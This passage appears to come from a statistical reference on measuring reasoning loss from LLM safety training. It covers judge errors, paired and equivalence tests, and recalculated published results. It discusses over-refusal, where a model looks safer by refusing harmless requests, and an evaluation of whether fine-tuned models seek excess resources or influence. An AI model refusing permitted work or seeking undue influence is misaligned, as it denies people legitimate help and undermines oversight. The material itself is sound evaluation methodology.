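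Estimating the error rates separately for each model removed the false confidence but gave an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. The PPI++ method did better. It starts from the rate that human labelers found in a small sample and adjusts it using the difference between the judge's rate on all responses and its rate on that sample. It gives the judge's labels little weight when the judge is poor. PPI++ estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, which has the right sign but is too large.

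*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that judges' errors vary between models in safety tests too. It reports results from running the StrongREJECT and HarmBench judges on the same 5.27 million responses from 25 models. StrongREJECT generally reported lower unsafe rates because its definition of harm is stricter. A constant gap between the judges would cancel in a before-and-after comparison, but this gap varied by up to 24 points across models. It differed substantially even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B model, and safety tax studies compare models related in this way. The judges cannot both be right, but without human labels the comparison does not show which one is.

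The same paper reexamines OpenAI's published comparison of its o1 model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On StrongReject, an automated judge rated about 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). Human labels gave 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.38). The judge had underrated the safety of both models, Claude by 11 points and o1 by less than 5.

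The measured change in a model's safety can also depend on the judge. Cho and colleagues scored models before and after training on mathematics, using the HarmBench judge and a second classifier that rates harm from 0 to 4. On 1,000 harmful prompts, reinforcement learning lowered one model's HarmBench unsafe rate from 62.6% to 38.0%, but its average score on the second classifier fell only slightly, from 2.90 to 2.76. On 178 hate-speech prompts, fine-tuning on worked solutions raised a model's score on the second classifier from 0.54 to 0.90, while its HarmBench rate fell slightly, from 6.7% to 5.6%.

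The best protection is to have people label a random sample of responses from both the original model and the safety-trained one. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 responses for any new method. If the sample contains a few dozen unsafe responses, that is enough to notice that a judge has started missing half of them, but not enough to measure a change of a few points.

### Refusing harmless requests

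A model can also look safer, even with a perfect judge, by refusing more requests of every kind. The unsafe rate counts only responses to harmful prompts, so a model that refused every request would score 0%. A model with a 60% unsafe rate could reach 20% by refusing two thirds of all requests at random, without getting better at recognizing harmful ones.

Researchers test for this over-refusal with sets such as XSTest, whose harmless prompts include a question about stabbing a balloon. Beyer and colleagues argue that papers should always report over-refusal next to safety, and note that many report only general ability. A reasoning test is a poor substitute for an over-refusal test, because the safety-trained DeepSeek models that refused over a third of XSTest's harmless prompts might have refused hardly any AIME problems.

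Over-refusal tests are also noisy. XSTest has 250 harmless prompts. In the comparison above, o1 answered about 232 of them and Claude 222, and this 4-point gap is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). Small increases in over-refusal can easily go unnoticed with this few prompts.

Some safety judges can also reward over-refusal. Some judges check whether the model refused, while others check whether its response was harmful. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) used one of each on the same fine-tuned models. The models complied with harmful prompts more often than they gave harmful responses, so some of their answers must have been safe without being refusals. For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, the two measures often moved in opposite directions during training. A judge that accepts only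 refusals will therefore score training that teaches careful, limited answers lower than training that teaches flat refusals.

### Incoherent text

Training can also damage a model so badly that it no longer writes sensible answers to harmful prompts. Such a model gives no harmful help only because it is unable to give any help.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues saw this in models fine-tuned on harmless tasks. Two of their datasets called for one-word or one-letter answers, and some models then answered safety questions with a single character. Llama Guard 3 labeled many of these meaningless responses unsafe. After training on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the judged harmfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Much of that increase probably came from incoherent answers being labeled unsafe.

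The HarmBench judge would probably count the same responses as safe, since its instructions exclude very short text. String matching would find no refusal phrase and label them unsafe. So the same breakdown could look like a safety gain in one paper and a safety loss in another.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and they computed it with GPT-2, a small older model. High values suggest incoherent text. The check misses responses where the model is stuck in a loop, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Reading a few dozen responses would catch both incoherence and looping.

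They argue more broadly that safety scores mean little without a capability target. Most papers on fine-tuning and safety choose the number of training rounds and other settings somewhat arbitrarily, whereas developers normally choose them to maximize task performance. A safety score from a checkpoint that nobody would deploy is therefore poor evidence about the models people will use. This argument is convincing, and it also applies to safety training, where a safety gain is worth reporting only if the model can still perform its task.

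### Comparison at matched safety

A recipe that changes a model very little will usually preserve its reasoning but add little safety, so comparing two recipes by reasoning loss alone favors the one with the weaker effect. Jiang and colleagues' comparison has this problem. R1-7B kept its LiveCodeBench score after training on SafeChain but lost more than half of it after training on GPT-3.5's safe replies. However, 95.2% of the GPT-3.5 version's responses on StrongReject were safe, compared with 53.4% of the SafeChain version's. The results therefore do not show which dataset would reduce reasoning less for the same amount of safety.

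Researchers can train each recipe at several strengths, for example by varying the number of safety examples or saving checkpoints during training. For each recipe, they then pick the checkpoint that reaches a chosen unsafe rate, such as 20%, and compare the reasoning scores. If no checkpoint lands exactly on the target, they can interpolate between the checkpoints on either side. They can skip this matching only when one recipe is better on both safety and reasoning. Beyer and colleagues apply the same rule to research on attacks, asking for comparisons at either a fixed budget or a fixed success rate.

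The judge's errors affect which checkpoints count as matched. Suppose recipe A trains a model to give short refusals and recipe B trains it to give long, careful answers. The judge catches 90% of unsafe responses from both, but it wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses and 15% of B's. These false-positive rates are realistic. Llama-Guard's was about 2% in the SafeChain pilot, and Wu and colleagues report 14.8% on answers for their most balanced classifier. When A's true unsafe rate is 20%, the judge reports 19.6%. B gets the same score when its true rate is about 6%. The matched checkpoint of B is therefore 14 points safer, and if each point of safety truly lowers reasoning by 0.10 points, it has lost an extra 1.4 points of reasoning. B would appear to lose more reasoning for the same safety gain even if the two recipes were equally efficient.

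Chance also limits how closely researchers can match checkpoints on safety. On 310 prompts, an unsafe rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.3 points. Even with a perfect judge, two checkpoints that both score 20% could differ by 6 points in their true rates.

Picking the checkpoint with the lowest judged unsafe rate can sacrifice a lot of accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a fine-tuning update to preserve safety, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained for school mathematics. The checkpoint that Llama Guard rated safest gave harmful responses to 2.5% of 1,840 prompts and scored 49.7% on mathematics. The most accurate checkpoint gave harmful responses to 3.2% and scored 67.8%. The difference in safety is about a dozen responses, which is within the noise, but it determined whether SafeLoRA appeared to lower accuracy by 19 points or by less than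 one, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

Researchers can also match checkpoints on reasoning scores and compare their safety, which is closer to what Vishnubhotla and colleagues propose. Reasoning tests have answer keys, so the safety judge does not affect which checkpoints match, although its errors still affect the safety comparison. AIME is too noisy for matching, and a larger test that the models have not saturated would work better.

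Whichever matching method they use, researchers should choose the checkpoints on one set of prompts and measure safety on another, keeping the temperature the same throughout because some refusals change with it. People should then label a sample of responses from each chosen checkpoint. If using a second judge would lead to different checkpoints and reverse the order of the two recipes, the comparison doesn't establish which recipe reduces reasoning performance less.

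## Testing for a loss, and for the absence of one

Even with sensible settings and correct scoring, a safety-trained model can score lower on AIME by chance, so researchers need to test whether a drop is larger than chance would usually produce. If they find no clear drop, they need a different test before concluding that the model lost nothing important.

### Comparing problem by problem

When two models take the same exam, an unusually hard set of problems lowers both scores, so much of the problem noise cancels in the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using this by subtracting the two models' scores on each problem and analyzing the differences. Let dᵢ be the original model's average score on problem i minus the safety-trained model's. The estimated tax is the mean of the dᵢ, and its standard error is

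standard deviation of the dᵢ / √n.

This paired comparison gives the same estimated tax as subtracting the two test scores, but usually with a smaller standard error. The variance of the difference is

(Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) / n,

where Var A and Var B are the variances of the two models' per-problem scores. Cov(A, B) is their covariance, which is large when both models find the same problems hard. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance term. If the two models' scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance. A model and its safety-trained version will often be more alike than that.

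The thirty-problem example from earlier has ten problems at each of three success probabilities: 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05. Suppose safety training leaves all of these unchanged. With 64 answers per problem, a calculation made for this reference gives a standard error for the difference in the two models' scores of 9.6 points if they are tested on different exams and 1.1 points if they are tested on the same one. With one answer per problem, using the same exam lowers the standard error only from 12.9 to 8.8 points, because the models' answers still vary independently.

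Sampling noise is therefore usually the larger part of the noise that remains after pairing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found this pattern on most tests. On MATH-500, the problem noise in a paired comparison was typically less than half the sampling noise. Between checkpoints trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about one sixth of the sampling noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant without pairing or repeated answers. Using either one reduced this to 8 points, and using both reduced it to between 2 and 4.

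The pattern can reverse at low temperatures, where answers vary less. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his examples, the probabilities of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, each probability becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

Problem noise can also be the main source of uncertainty even after averaging over many answers. When Gkountouras and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model on the AIME 2024 problems themselves, without the correct answers, its score on them rose by 12.1 points. The 95% interval, based on 32 answers per problem and a paired comparison, ran from 5.3 to 19.8. That implies a standard error of about 3.7 points, of which sampling noise alone would produce only about 1.4, judging by their repeated evaluations. Most of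 the uncertainty arises because training helped much more on some problems than on others. Pairing cancels only differences in how hard the problems are, so this variation remains.

Tests whose questions come in related groups need a further correction. Miller's clustered standard error for a paired comparison is equivalent to

(1/n) × √(sum over groups of Sg²),

where Sg is the sum of dᵢ − d̄ over the problems in group g, and d̄ is the mean difference. If every problem in a group shows a larger loss than average, the deviations add up and Sg² is large. If large and small losses are mixed within each group, they mostly cancel.

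*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models that differed by 6.6 points on MMLU-Pro. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect that gap. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects, and correcting for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the whole test contains. Safety training could have a similar effect on GPQA if it makes a model refuse mainly chemistry and biology questions.

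### One answer per problem

When each model answers each problem once, a problem can be lost (solved only before safety training), gained (solved only after it) or unchanged. McNemar's test, a form of the sign test, uses only the lost and gained problems. If safety training had no effect, each of these problems would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the probability that fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed losses and gains, in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

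If a model loses five problems and gains none, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. With six losses and no gains, it is 0.031. A drop of fewer than six problems, or 20 points, therefore cannot be significant on a thirty-problem test. If the model also gains any problems, the net drop must be larger to be significant.

| Problems gained | Fewest losses needed | Drop in score (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
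| 0 | 6 | 20.0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 23.3 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 26.7 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 30.0 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 13 | 30.0 | 0.049 |

Some gains are likely even when a model has become worse. In the worked example, two runs of an unchanged model would disagree on about seven of the thirty problems, with roughly equal numbers of gains and losses. So in practice, a drop will often have to reach seven to nine problems to be significant.

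These p-values come from the exact form of the test. A common approximation works well when many problems change, but *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the rule of using the exact test when fewer than 25 do, as will almost always happen on AIME. The choice can matter even on large benchmarks. Kotawala compared two models that differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The approximate test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test 0.054.

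Five losses and no gains would be significant under two less strict versions of the test. A one-sided test checks only for losses, which halves the p-value to 0.031. This is reasonable if researchers choose it before seeing the results and would treat a gain the same as no change. The mid-p test includes only half the probability of the exact split observed, and also gives 0.031. Neither version on its own makes four losses and no gains significant.

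With enough questions, the same test can find very small losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applied a one-sided exact test to Llama 3.1 8B after changes that made it cheaper to run. Accuracy across several datasets dropped by only 0.79 points, but the p-value was about 0.00002.

### The smallest loss a test can find

Before running a test, researchers can calculate its minimum detectable tax, the smallest true loss that the test would detect 80% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, this is 2.80 standard errors of the difference. The observed drop has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true loss were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed drop would fall short half the time, so the true loss has to be 0.84 standard errors larger to be detected 80% of the time.

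In the worked example, sampling noise gives the difference a standard error of √(2W/(nk)), or about 8.8/√k points. The table, calculated for this reference, shows the effect of changing the number of answers per problem.

| Answers per problem, each model (k) | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant drop | Minimum detectable tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
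| 16 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| 64 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |

These figures assume that both models give k independent answers to the same thirty problems, that their answers are about equally variable, and that the normal approximation holds. The approximation is too optimistic in the first row, where the exact test requires a drop of at least 20 points. The figures also apply only to these two checkpoints and these thirty problems, so they leave out differences between training runs and uncertainty about how the models would do on other problems.

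The example is fairly typical. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the rule of thumb that, with one answer per problem, the standard error of a paired difference is about √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy of either model. For a score of 50% on thirty problems, the standard error is 9.1 points.

Small losses take many answers to detect because halving the minimum detectable tax quadruples the number needed. Detecting a 2-point tax in the worked example would take about 150 answers per problem from each model.

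For a claim about similar problems in general, the standard error must also include how much the loss varies from problem to problem. If safety training multiplies the odds of solving each problem by 0.6, as in an earlier example, the minimum detectable tax at 64 answers rises only from 3.1 to 3.9 points. If the effect varies as much as it did in Gkountouras and colleagues' experiment, the minimum rises to about 10 points. Spreading the same number of answers over 240 problems would reduce the 10 points to 4.6.

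In a similar calculation for 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, Miller reports that going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. A small arithmetic error in the variance affects both figures, which are 12.9 and 6.8 points when recalculated for this reference. Even with unlimited answers per question, the minimum would be 5.7 points, because the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions.

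Kotawala uses the same minimum detectable effect and adds a resolution ratio, q, for judging a difference after the test. q is the number of problems in the test divided by the number needed to detect a true difference of the observed size 80% of the time. If q is at least 1, the observed difference is at least 2.80 standard errors. For example, a 5-point drop with 16 answers per problem is significant (p = 0.02), but q is only 0.66. The drop is probably not pure chance, but a test this size would often miss a true loss of 5 points. With the number of problems fixed at thirty, about 24 answers per problem would raise q to 1.

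Low resolution is common even on much larger tests. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons between small open models on four tests, including HellaSwag, and 11 had a ratio below 1. Those 11 included every comparison where the models differed by 2 points or less. Every comparison with a difference above 5 points had a ratio of at least 1.

Ordinary power calculators can also mislead researchers planning a paired test. In one of Kotawala's examples, three widely used formulas or tools give 515 questions for a comparison that needs 1,028. The error arises when the user multiplies the tool's figure for a single model by one minus the correlation, which ignores that both models' scores vary.

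### Showing that a loss is small

A non-significant drop doesn't prove that a method has no safety tax, because the test may have been too small to detect one. In the worked example, a test with 16 answers per problem would miss a true tax of 4 points 55% of the time, and a test with one answer per problem would miss it more than 90% of the time. If a non-significant result counted as proof of no tax, researchers could get that proof most easily by running the weakest test.

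Equivalence testing requires evidence for the claim that there is no meaningful loss. Before running the benchmark, researchers choose an equivalence margin, the largest loss they would regard as unimportant. Afterwards, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the tax and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero. Statisticians call this the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST) because it is the same as running two separate tests at the 5% level, one showing that any loss is smaller than the margin and the other showing that any gain is. Developers who do not mind a gain need only the test for a loss, so they can check just that the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

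Suppose the margin is 3 points and the safety-trained model scores 2 points lower than the original on the thirty problems. The conclusion depends on how many answers the researchers collected, according to calculations for this reference.

| Answers per problem | 95% interval for the tax | 90% interval for the tax | Significant loss? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | −2.3 to 6.3 | −1.6 to 5.6 | No | No |
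| 64 | −0.1 to 4.1 | 0.2 to 3.8 | No | No |
| 256 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 1.1 to 2.9 | Yes | Yes |

With 16 or 64 answers, the researchers can claim neither a loss nor equivalence, and can conclude only that the test was too small. With 16 answers, even two identical scores would not establish equivalence, because the 90% interval would run from −3.6 to 3.6.

With 256 answers, the loss is real but smaller than the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, gives an example of this. Four of the 12 models tested for equivalence did significantly better in one language than the other, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin. The same margin would be far too wide for a safety tax on AIME, since it would allow a model to lose three of the thirty problems.

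The choice of margin can decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of language models by their prediction error on text. Five pairs were equivalent at a margin of 0.02, and all ten at 0.03. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the data can often get the answer they want. *PRISM* (2026), a study of methods for steering models that use software tools, added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after its main results were known. All five comparisons passed, but the paper rightly labels the analysis exploratory.

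Few papers set a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, whose weights take up less memory, performs about as well as the original. No claim came with a numerical margin set in advance. The models' answers to individual test questions were not released for any of the claims either, so readers could not run the equivalence test themselves.

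Singh also shows that nearly equal scores can hide many changed answers. Two compressed versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model differed by 0.58 points on 1,000 GSM8K problems. But 9.1% of the problems were solved only by one version, and 8.5% only by the other. The more often answers change, the larger the test has to be. Singh calculates that this comparison would need 2,730 problems for a 2-point margin.

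That requirement is too low for a two-sided claim. Singh's formula uses 2.49 standard errors, which gives an 80% chance of ruling out a loss as large as the margin if the models are truly equal. The chance of ruling out both a loss and a gain that large is only about 60%, by a calculation made for this reference. Raising it to 80% takes 2.93 standard errors and nearly 40% more problems. In the worked example, showing equivalence within 3 points would take about 73 answers per problem from each model, or 53 if only losses matter. Detecting a true loss of 3 points takes a similar number, 67.

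### Null tests

Researchers can check their whole procedure with a null test, which compares two sets of results that should differ only by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether methods that make a model cheaper to run also make its responses worse. Another language model rated each response from 1 to 7. Kaplan combined two null tests with a margin of 0.3 points, set before the run.

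In the first null test, the unmodified model answered 220 prompts twice. The second set of answers was rated 0.05 points lower on average (95% interval for the difference: −0.18 to 0.08). The second null test used a way to speed up text generation that provably leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. Any difference in that test would point to a software fault, and the test found two such faults during development. One method of compressing the weights then passed the equivalence test, but a more aggressive one did not.

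*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) applied a similar approach to changes in behavior after fine-tuning. One measure was how often a model declined chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required. Kaplan had each of 40 model versions answer every question twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero for two of the 40 versions, the number expected by chance.

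The October study also reported minimum detectable changes. For the reasoning model in its normal mode, the minimum was about 3 points on the questions about resources and influence, which had 180 prompts built from 30 basic questions. For refusal of harmful requests, which the study tested with only 35 questions, the minimum was 11 to 23 points, depending on the comparison.

When Kaplan found no change, the study reported the smallest range around zero that contained the 90% interval, so that readers could judge whether the range was narrow enough. The study states that the reference values of 5 percentage points and 0.3 rating points, unlike the September margin, were not fixed before the measurements, although Kaplan had used the 5-point value in planning. The results are therefore useful limits on how large a change could be, but weaker evidence of equivalence than a test with a preset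 margin would provide.

Such limits apply only to the settings tested. After training on medical advice that was 75% harmful, the reasoning model declined extra resources or influence almost as often as a version trained only on correct advice. Its rate was 1.2 points lower, with a 95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher. When Kaplan switched off the models' reasoning, the gap grew to 30 points.

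In a null test, researchers score the original model twice, using the full procedure with a different random seed each time. In the worked example, with 16 answers per problem, the two scores should be within 4.3 points of each other 95% of the time. A much larger gap suggests a fault, such as a change of settings between runs. If the scores agree, researchers can pool them, which reduces the standard error of the estimated tax by 13%.

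Pooling also helps when a paper compares several training methods with one original model. If the original model scores high by chance, every method appears to have a tax. In a pilot for the September study, this shared error accounted for about half the variance in each method's result. Sampling the original model twice reduced that share to 12%.

### Counting gains as zero

The definition by Sun and colleagues counts every apparent gain as zero, which biases estimates of the tax upward. When the true tax is zero, the bias is about 0.4 times the standard error of the difference. In the worked example, that is 3.5 points with one answer per problem, 0.9 with 16 answers and 0.4 with 64.

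Combining studies makes this false tax look more certain, because chance gains no longer offset chance losses. If twenty equally precise studies measured a true tax of zero and each counted gains as zero, their average would typically be about three standard errors above zero, according to a calculation made for this reference. A reader could mistake that for strong evidence of a tax. The same happens within a single paper that counts gains as zero on each test before averaging. Researchers who want to report a tax that is never negative should average the signed differences before setting a negative result to zero.

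### Choosing the best result

Selecting a checkpoint by its test score can hide a real tax. Suppose researchers save ten equally good checkpoints during safety training and score each on AIME with 16 answers per problem. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 2.4 points too high, so a true tax of 2.4 points would not show up. With one answer per problem, it would be about 9.5 points too high. The same bias inflates the score of whichever training method comes out best in a comparison.

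As with temperature settings, the remedy is to make the choice on problems that are not in the test. Gkountouras and colleagues, for example, chose their learning rates on separate mathematics problems and kept them fixed for every reported test.

In Kaplan's October study, an estimate shrank when it was measured again on new questions. A preliminary run covered seven kinds of behavior, and one of the clearest changes was a drop of about 18 points in how often the model declined extra resources or influence. Kaplan then wrote new questions for this behavior and found a drop of 12 points. That is within the preliminary interval of about 7 to 30 points, so the two results are compatible. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers follow up a result because it was large.

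Running many comparisons also produces false alarms. A paper that tests five training methods on four benchmarks makes 20 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no method had any effect, the chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons and 64 answers per problem, the smallest significant drop in the worked example would rise from 2.1 to 3.3 points.

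### One training run

A significant loss in one safety-trained checkpoint may be weak evidence about the recipe that produced it, because two models trained by the same recipe can also differ significantly. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found such a difference in one of two configurations it trained with two random seeds each. The difference in prediction error was only 0.013, but its 95% interval excluded zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. The pairs were significantly different more often than chance would explain on one question-answering test, but less often than expected on HellaSwag.

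Gkountouras and colleagues reported an AIME 2024 score of 44.6 for one trained model, and three identical training runs scored 46.0, 46.2 and 42.6. The standard deviation of the four scores is 1.7 points. Sampling noise alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 1.1 points. Because variances add, differences between the trained models contribute about 1.3 points, although four runs give only a rough estimate.

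Some recipes vary little between seeds. In Kaplan's October study, two models trained entirely on harmful advice with different seeds declined extra resources or influence 12.1 and 12.4 points less often than the comparison model. But when two methods score similarly, even the choice of a small data sample can matter. Singh compressed models with two methods that both need example text to adjust the weights. Drawing a different sample of that text reversed their ranking in five of eight comparisons.

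If researchers train r models with the same recipe, the variance of the estimated tax on a fixed test is

(T + W/(nk)) / r + W/(nk₀),

where T is the variance between training runs, k is the number of answers per problem from each trained model, and k₀ is the number from the original.

Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, and the original model gives 64 answers per problem. If one trained model also gives 64, the minimum detectable tax is 3.1 points for that checkpoint and 4.8 points for the recipe. Using five trained models that each give 13 answers per problem lowers the recipe's figure to 3.5 points, with almost the same total number of answers. The true figure would be somewhat higher than 3.5, because researchers have to estimate the variation between runs from only five models.

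## Published safety tax results recalculated

Most papers on the safety tax report percentages without standard errors, but readers can often calculate the uncertainty from the percentages and test sizes. Some published losses are far too large to be noise. Many others are differences of only a few test problems, and most claims to have avoided a loss also rest on differences that small. The counts, z-scores and intervals below were calculated for this reference.

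### What the studies measured

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal or SafeChain. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five of DeepSeek's distilled models on the STAR-1 dataset, in which each refusal follows reasoning about written safety rules. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on safety and reasoning data together. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) also used the DirectRefusal data, but with a different training method. Cho and colleagues studied the reverse problem of whether training a model to reason makes it less safe.

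| Study | Models | Reasoning tests (problems) | Answers per problem | Temperature | Safety judge | Reported change in average reasoning score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Three, 32B | AIME 2024 (30), GPQA Diamond (198), MATH-500 (500) | Not stated | Not stated | BeaverTails classifier | s1.1-32B: −7.1 (SafeChain), −30.9 (DirectRefusal) | Not stated |
| Wang and colleagues | Five, 1.5B to 32B | AIME 2024 (30), MATH-500 (500), GPQA Diamond (198), HumanEval (164), MMLU-Pro (12,102) | 1 | 0 | Llama Guard | −1.2, −3.0, −1.1, −1.4, +1.3 | Not stated |
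| Sun and colleagues | Three, 1.5B to 14B | AIME 2024 (30), MATH-500 (500), LiveCodeBench (166), HumanEval (164), MMLU (not stated) | Not stated | Not stated | Mainly Llama Guard | +1.5, −0.7, +0.5 | Not stated |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Three, 7B to 14B | AIME 2024, GPQA, and the coding tests HumanEval+ and MBPP+ | 8 | 0.6 | Llama Guard 3 | Shown only in plots | Not stated |
| Cho and colleagues | Eight, 7B to 32B | AIME 2024, MATH-500, GSM8K | Not stated | Not stated | HarmBench judge and a harm-scoring model | Not applicable (reasoning training) | 95% intervals for safety only |

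Sun and colleagues state in their submission checklist that their paper reports error bars, but its results tables have none. Xue and Mirzasoleiman sampled eight answers at a sensible temperature, and Wang and colleagues tested five models and included a very large test. Cho and colleagues compared each model with its own starting point, prompt by prompt, and gave confidence intervals. No study in the table combined all of these good practices.

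### Counting the answers behind a score

Readers can sometimes infer the number of answers per problem when a paper does not give it. If a model gives k answers to each of n problems, its score is the number of correct answers divided by nk. With one answer per problem, an AIME score must therefore be a multiple of 1/30, such as 3.33%, 6.67% or 10.00%. With eight answers per problem, only about one in eight possible scores is a multiple of 1/30.

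Sun and colleagues list 24 AIME scores in their main comparison, and all 24 are multiples of 1/30. If they had averaged just two answers per problem, about half the scores should have fallen between those multiples, and the chance of none doing so would be about one in 17 million. Each problem must have been marked either right or wrong. A majority vote over several answers would also give one mark per problem, but the simplest explanation is one answer each. Huang and colleagues' scores also match whole numbers of correct answers on all three tests.

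The check can also show that researchers averaged many answers per problem. *RealSafe-R1* (2025), another study that fine-tuned DeepSeek's distilled models for safety, reports an AIME 2024 score of 50.57 for its 8-billion-parameter model, which is possible only with at least 29 answers per problem. The AIME scores in Cho and colleagues seem to come from different designs, because 13.3 and 53.3 fit one answer per problem but 15.6 and 24.0 do not.

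Scores that no whole number of correct answers could produce indicate errors. In the main results of Sun and colleagues, one MATH-500 score is 93.06, although 465 correct answers would give 93.0 and 466 would give 93.2. This error is too small to matter in practice. A second one affects how a rival method looks. The 14-billion-parameter model trained on STAR-1 is listed at 88.60 on MATH-500 and 79.90 on HumanEval, but the HumanEval score should be 79.88 if the model solved 131 of the 164 problems.

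Wang and colleagues reported 88.6 and 79.9 for their own 14-billion-parameter model, so Sun and colleagues probably copied both figures from the earlier paper. That paper also gave the original model 88.6 on MATH-500, so STAR-1 training had not lowered its score there. But Sun and colleagues list the original model at 94.0, so the STAR-1 version seems to solve 27 fewer problems. This is the largest MATH-500 loss in their table, and it probably comes from comparing scores from two laboratories.

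### Losses after training on refusals

Huang and colleagues' main results are for s1.1-32B. The original model solved 12 of 30 problems on AIME, or 40%, and the version trained on SafeChain solved nine, or 30%. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.122, or 12.2 points.

The z-score is the observed fall divided by its standard error. Here it is 10/12.2, or about 0.8, well below the 1.96 needed for significance. The table repeats the calculation for each test and dataset.

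| Training data | Test | Correct answers | Fall (points) | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | AIME 2024 | 12 to 9 of 30 | 10.0 | −14.0 to 34.0 | 0.8 |
| SafeChain | GPQA Diamond | 116 to 102 of 198 | 7.1 | −2.7 to 16.8 | 1.4 |
| SafeChain | MATH-500 | 458 to 437 of 500 | 4.2 | 0.4 to 8.0 | 2.2 |
| DirectRefusal | AIME 2024 | 12 to 4 of 30 | 26.7 | 5.3 to 48.0 | 2.4 |
| DirectRefusal | GPQA Diamond | 116 to 70 of 198 | 23.2 | 13.7 to 32.8 | 4.8 |
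| DirectRefusal | MATH-500 | 458 to 244 of 500 | 42.8 | 37.8 to 47.8 | 16.7 |

The largest drop with SafeChain, 10 points on AIME, is the weakest evidence of a safety tax because chance could easily produce it. The 4.2-point drop on MATH-500 is significant on its own (p = 0.03), but not after a Bonferroni correction for three tests, which requires a z-score of about 2.4.

These z-scores are probably too low, because the calculation ignores that both versions answered the same problems. Huang and colleagues do not publish results for each problem, so readers cannot run the paired test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* offers a rough substitute, a rule of thumb that pairing makes the standard error of the difference about √2 times smaller. The z-scores for SafeChain would then be about 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1. The drop in score from the original s1.1-32B to the SafeChain version is probably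 not due to chance alone, and is most likely a few points on MATH-500, though the AIME results add almost no evidence for this.

Scores clearly fell on GPQA and MATH-500 after DirectRefusal training. The 27-point drop on AIME is less conclusive than its size suggests. The trained model solved four AIME problems, and the drop is significant under the exact paired test if the original model also solved at least two of those four, but not if it solved fewer.

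The z-scores measure only the noise in the test, so they don't show why the scores fell. Cho and colleagues' results add to the earlier doubts about the scoring. Both studies gave s1.1-32B a score of 91.6 on MATH-500. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the chat model it was made from, Huang and colleagues reported 65.2 and Cho and colleagues 81.6, a gap of 82 problems. Huang and colleagues' setup apparently missed about a fifth of the chat model's correct answers. If it missed the same share after DirectRefusal training, the trained model's true score was about 61 rather than 48.8. The loss would still be about 30 points, although refusals of ordinary problems might account for part of it.

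Before safety training, s1.1-32B solved 12 AIME problems in one study and 16 in the other. This four-problem gap is larger than the three-problem loss after SafeChain training.

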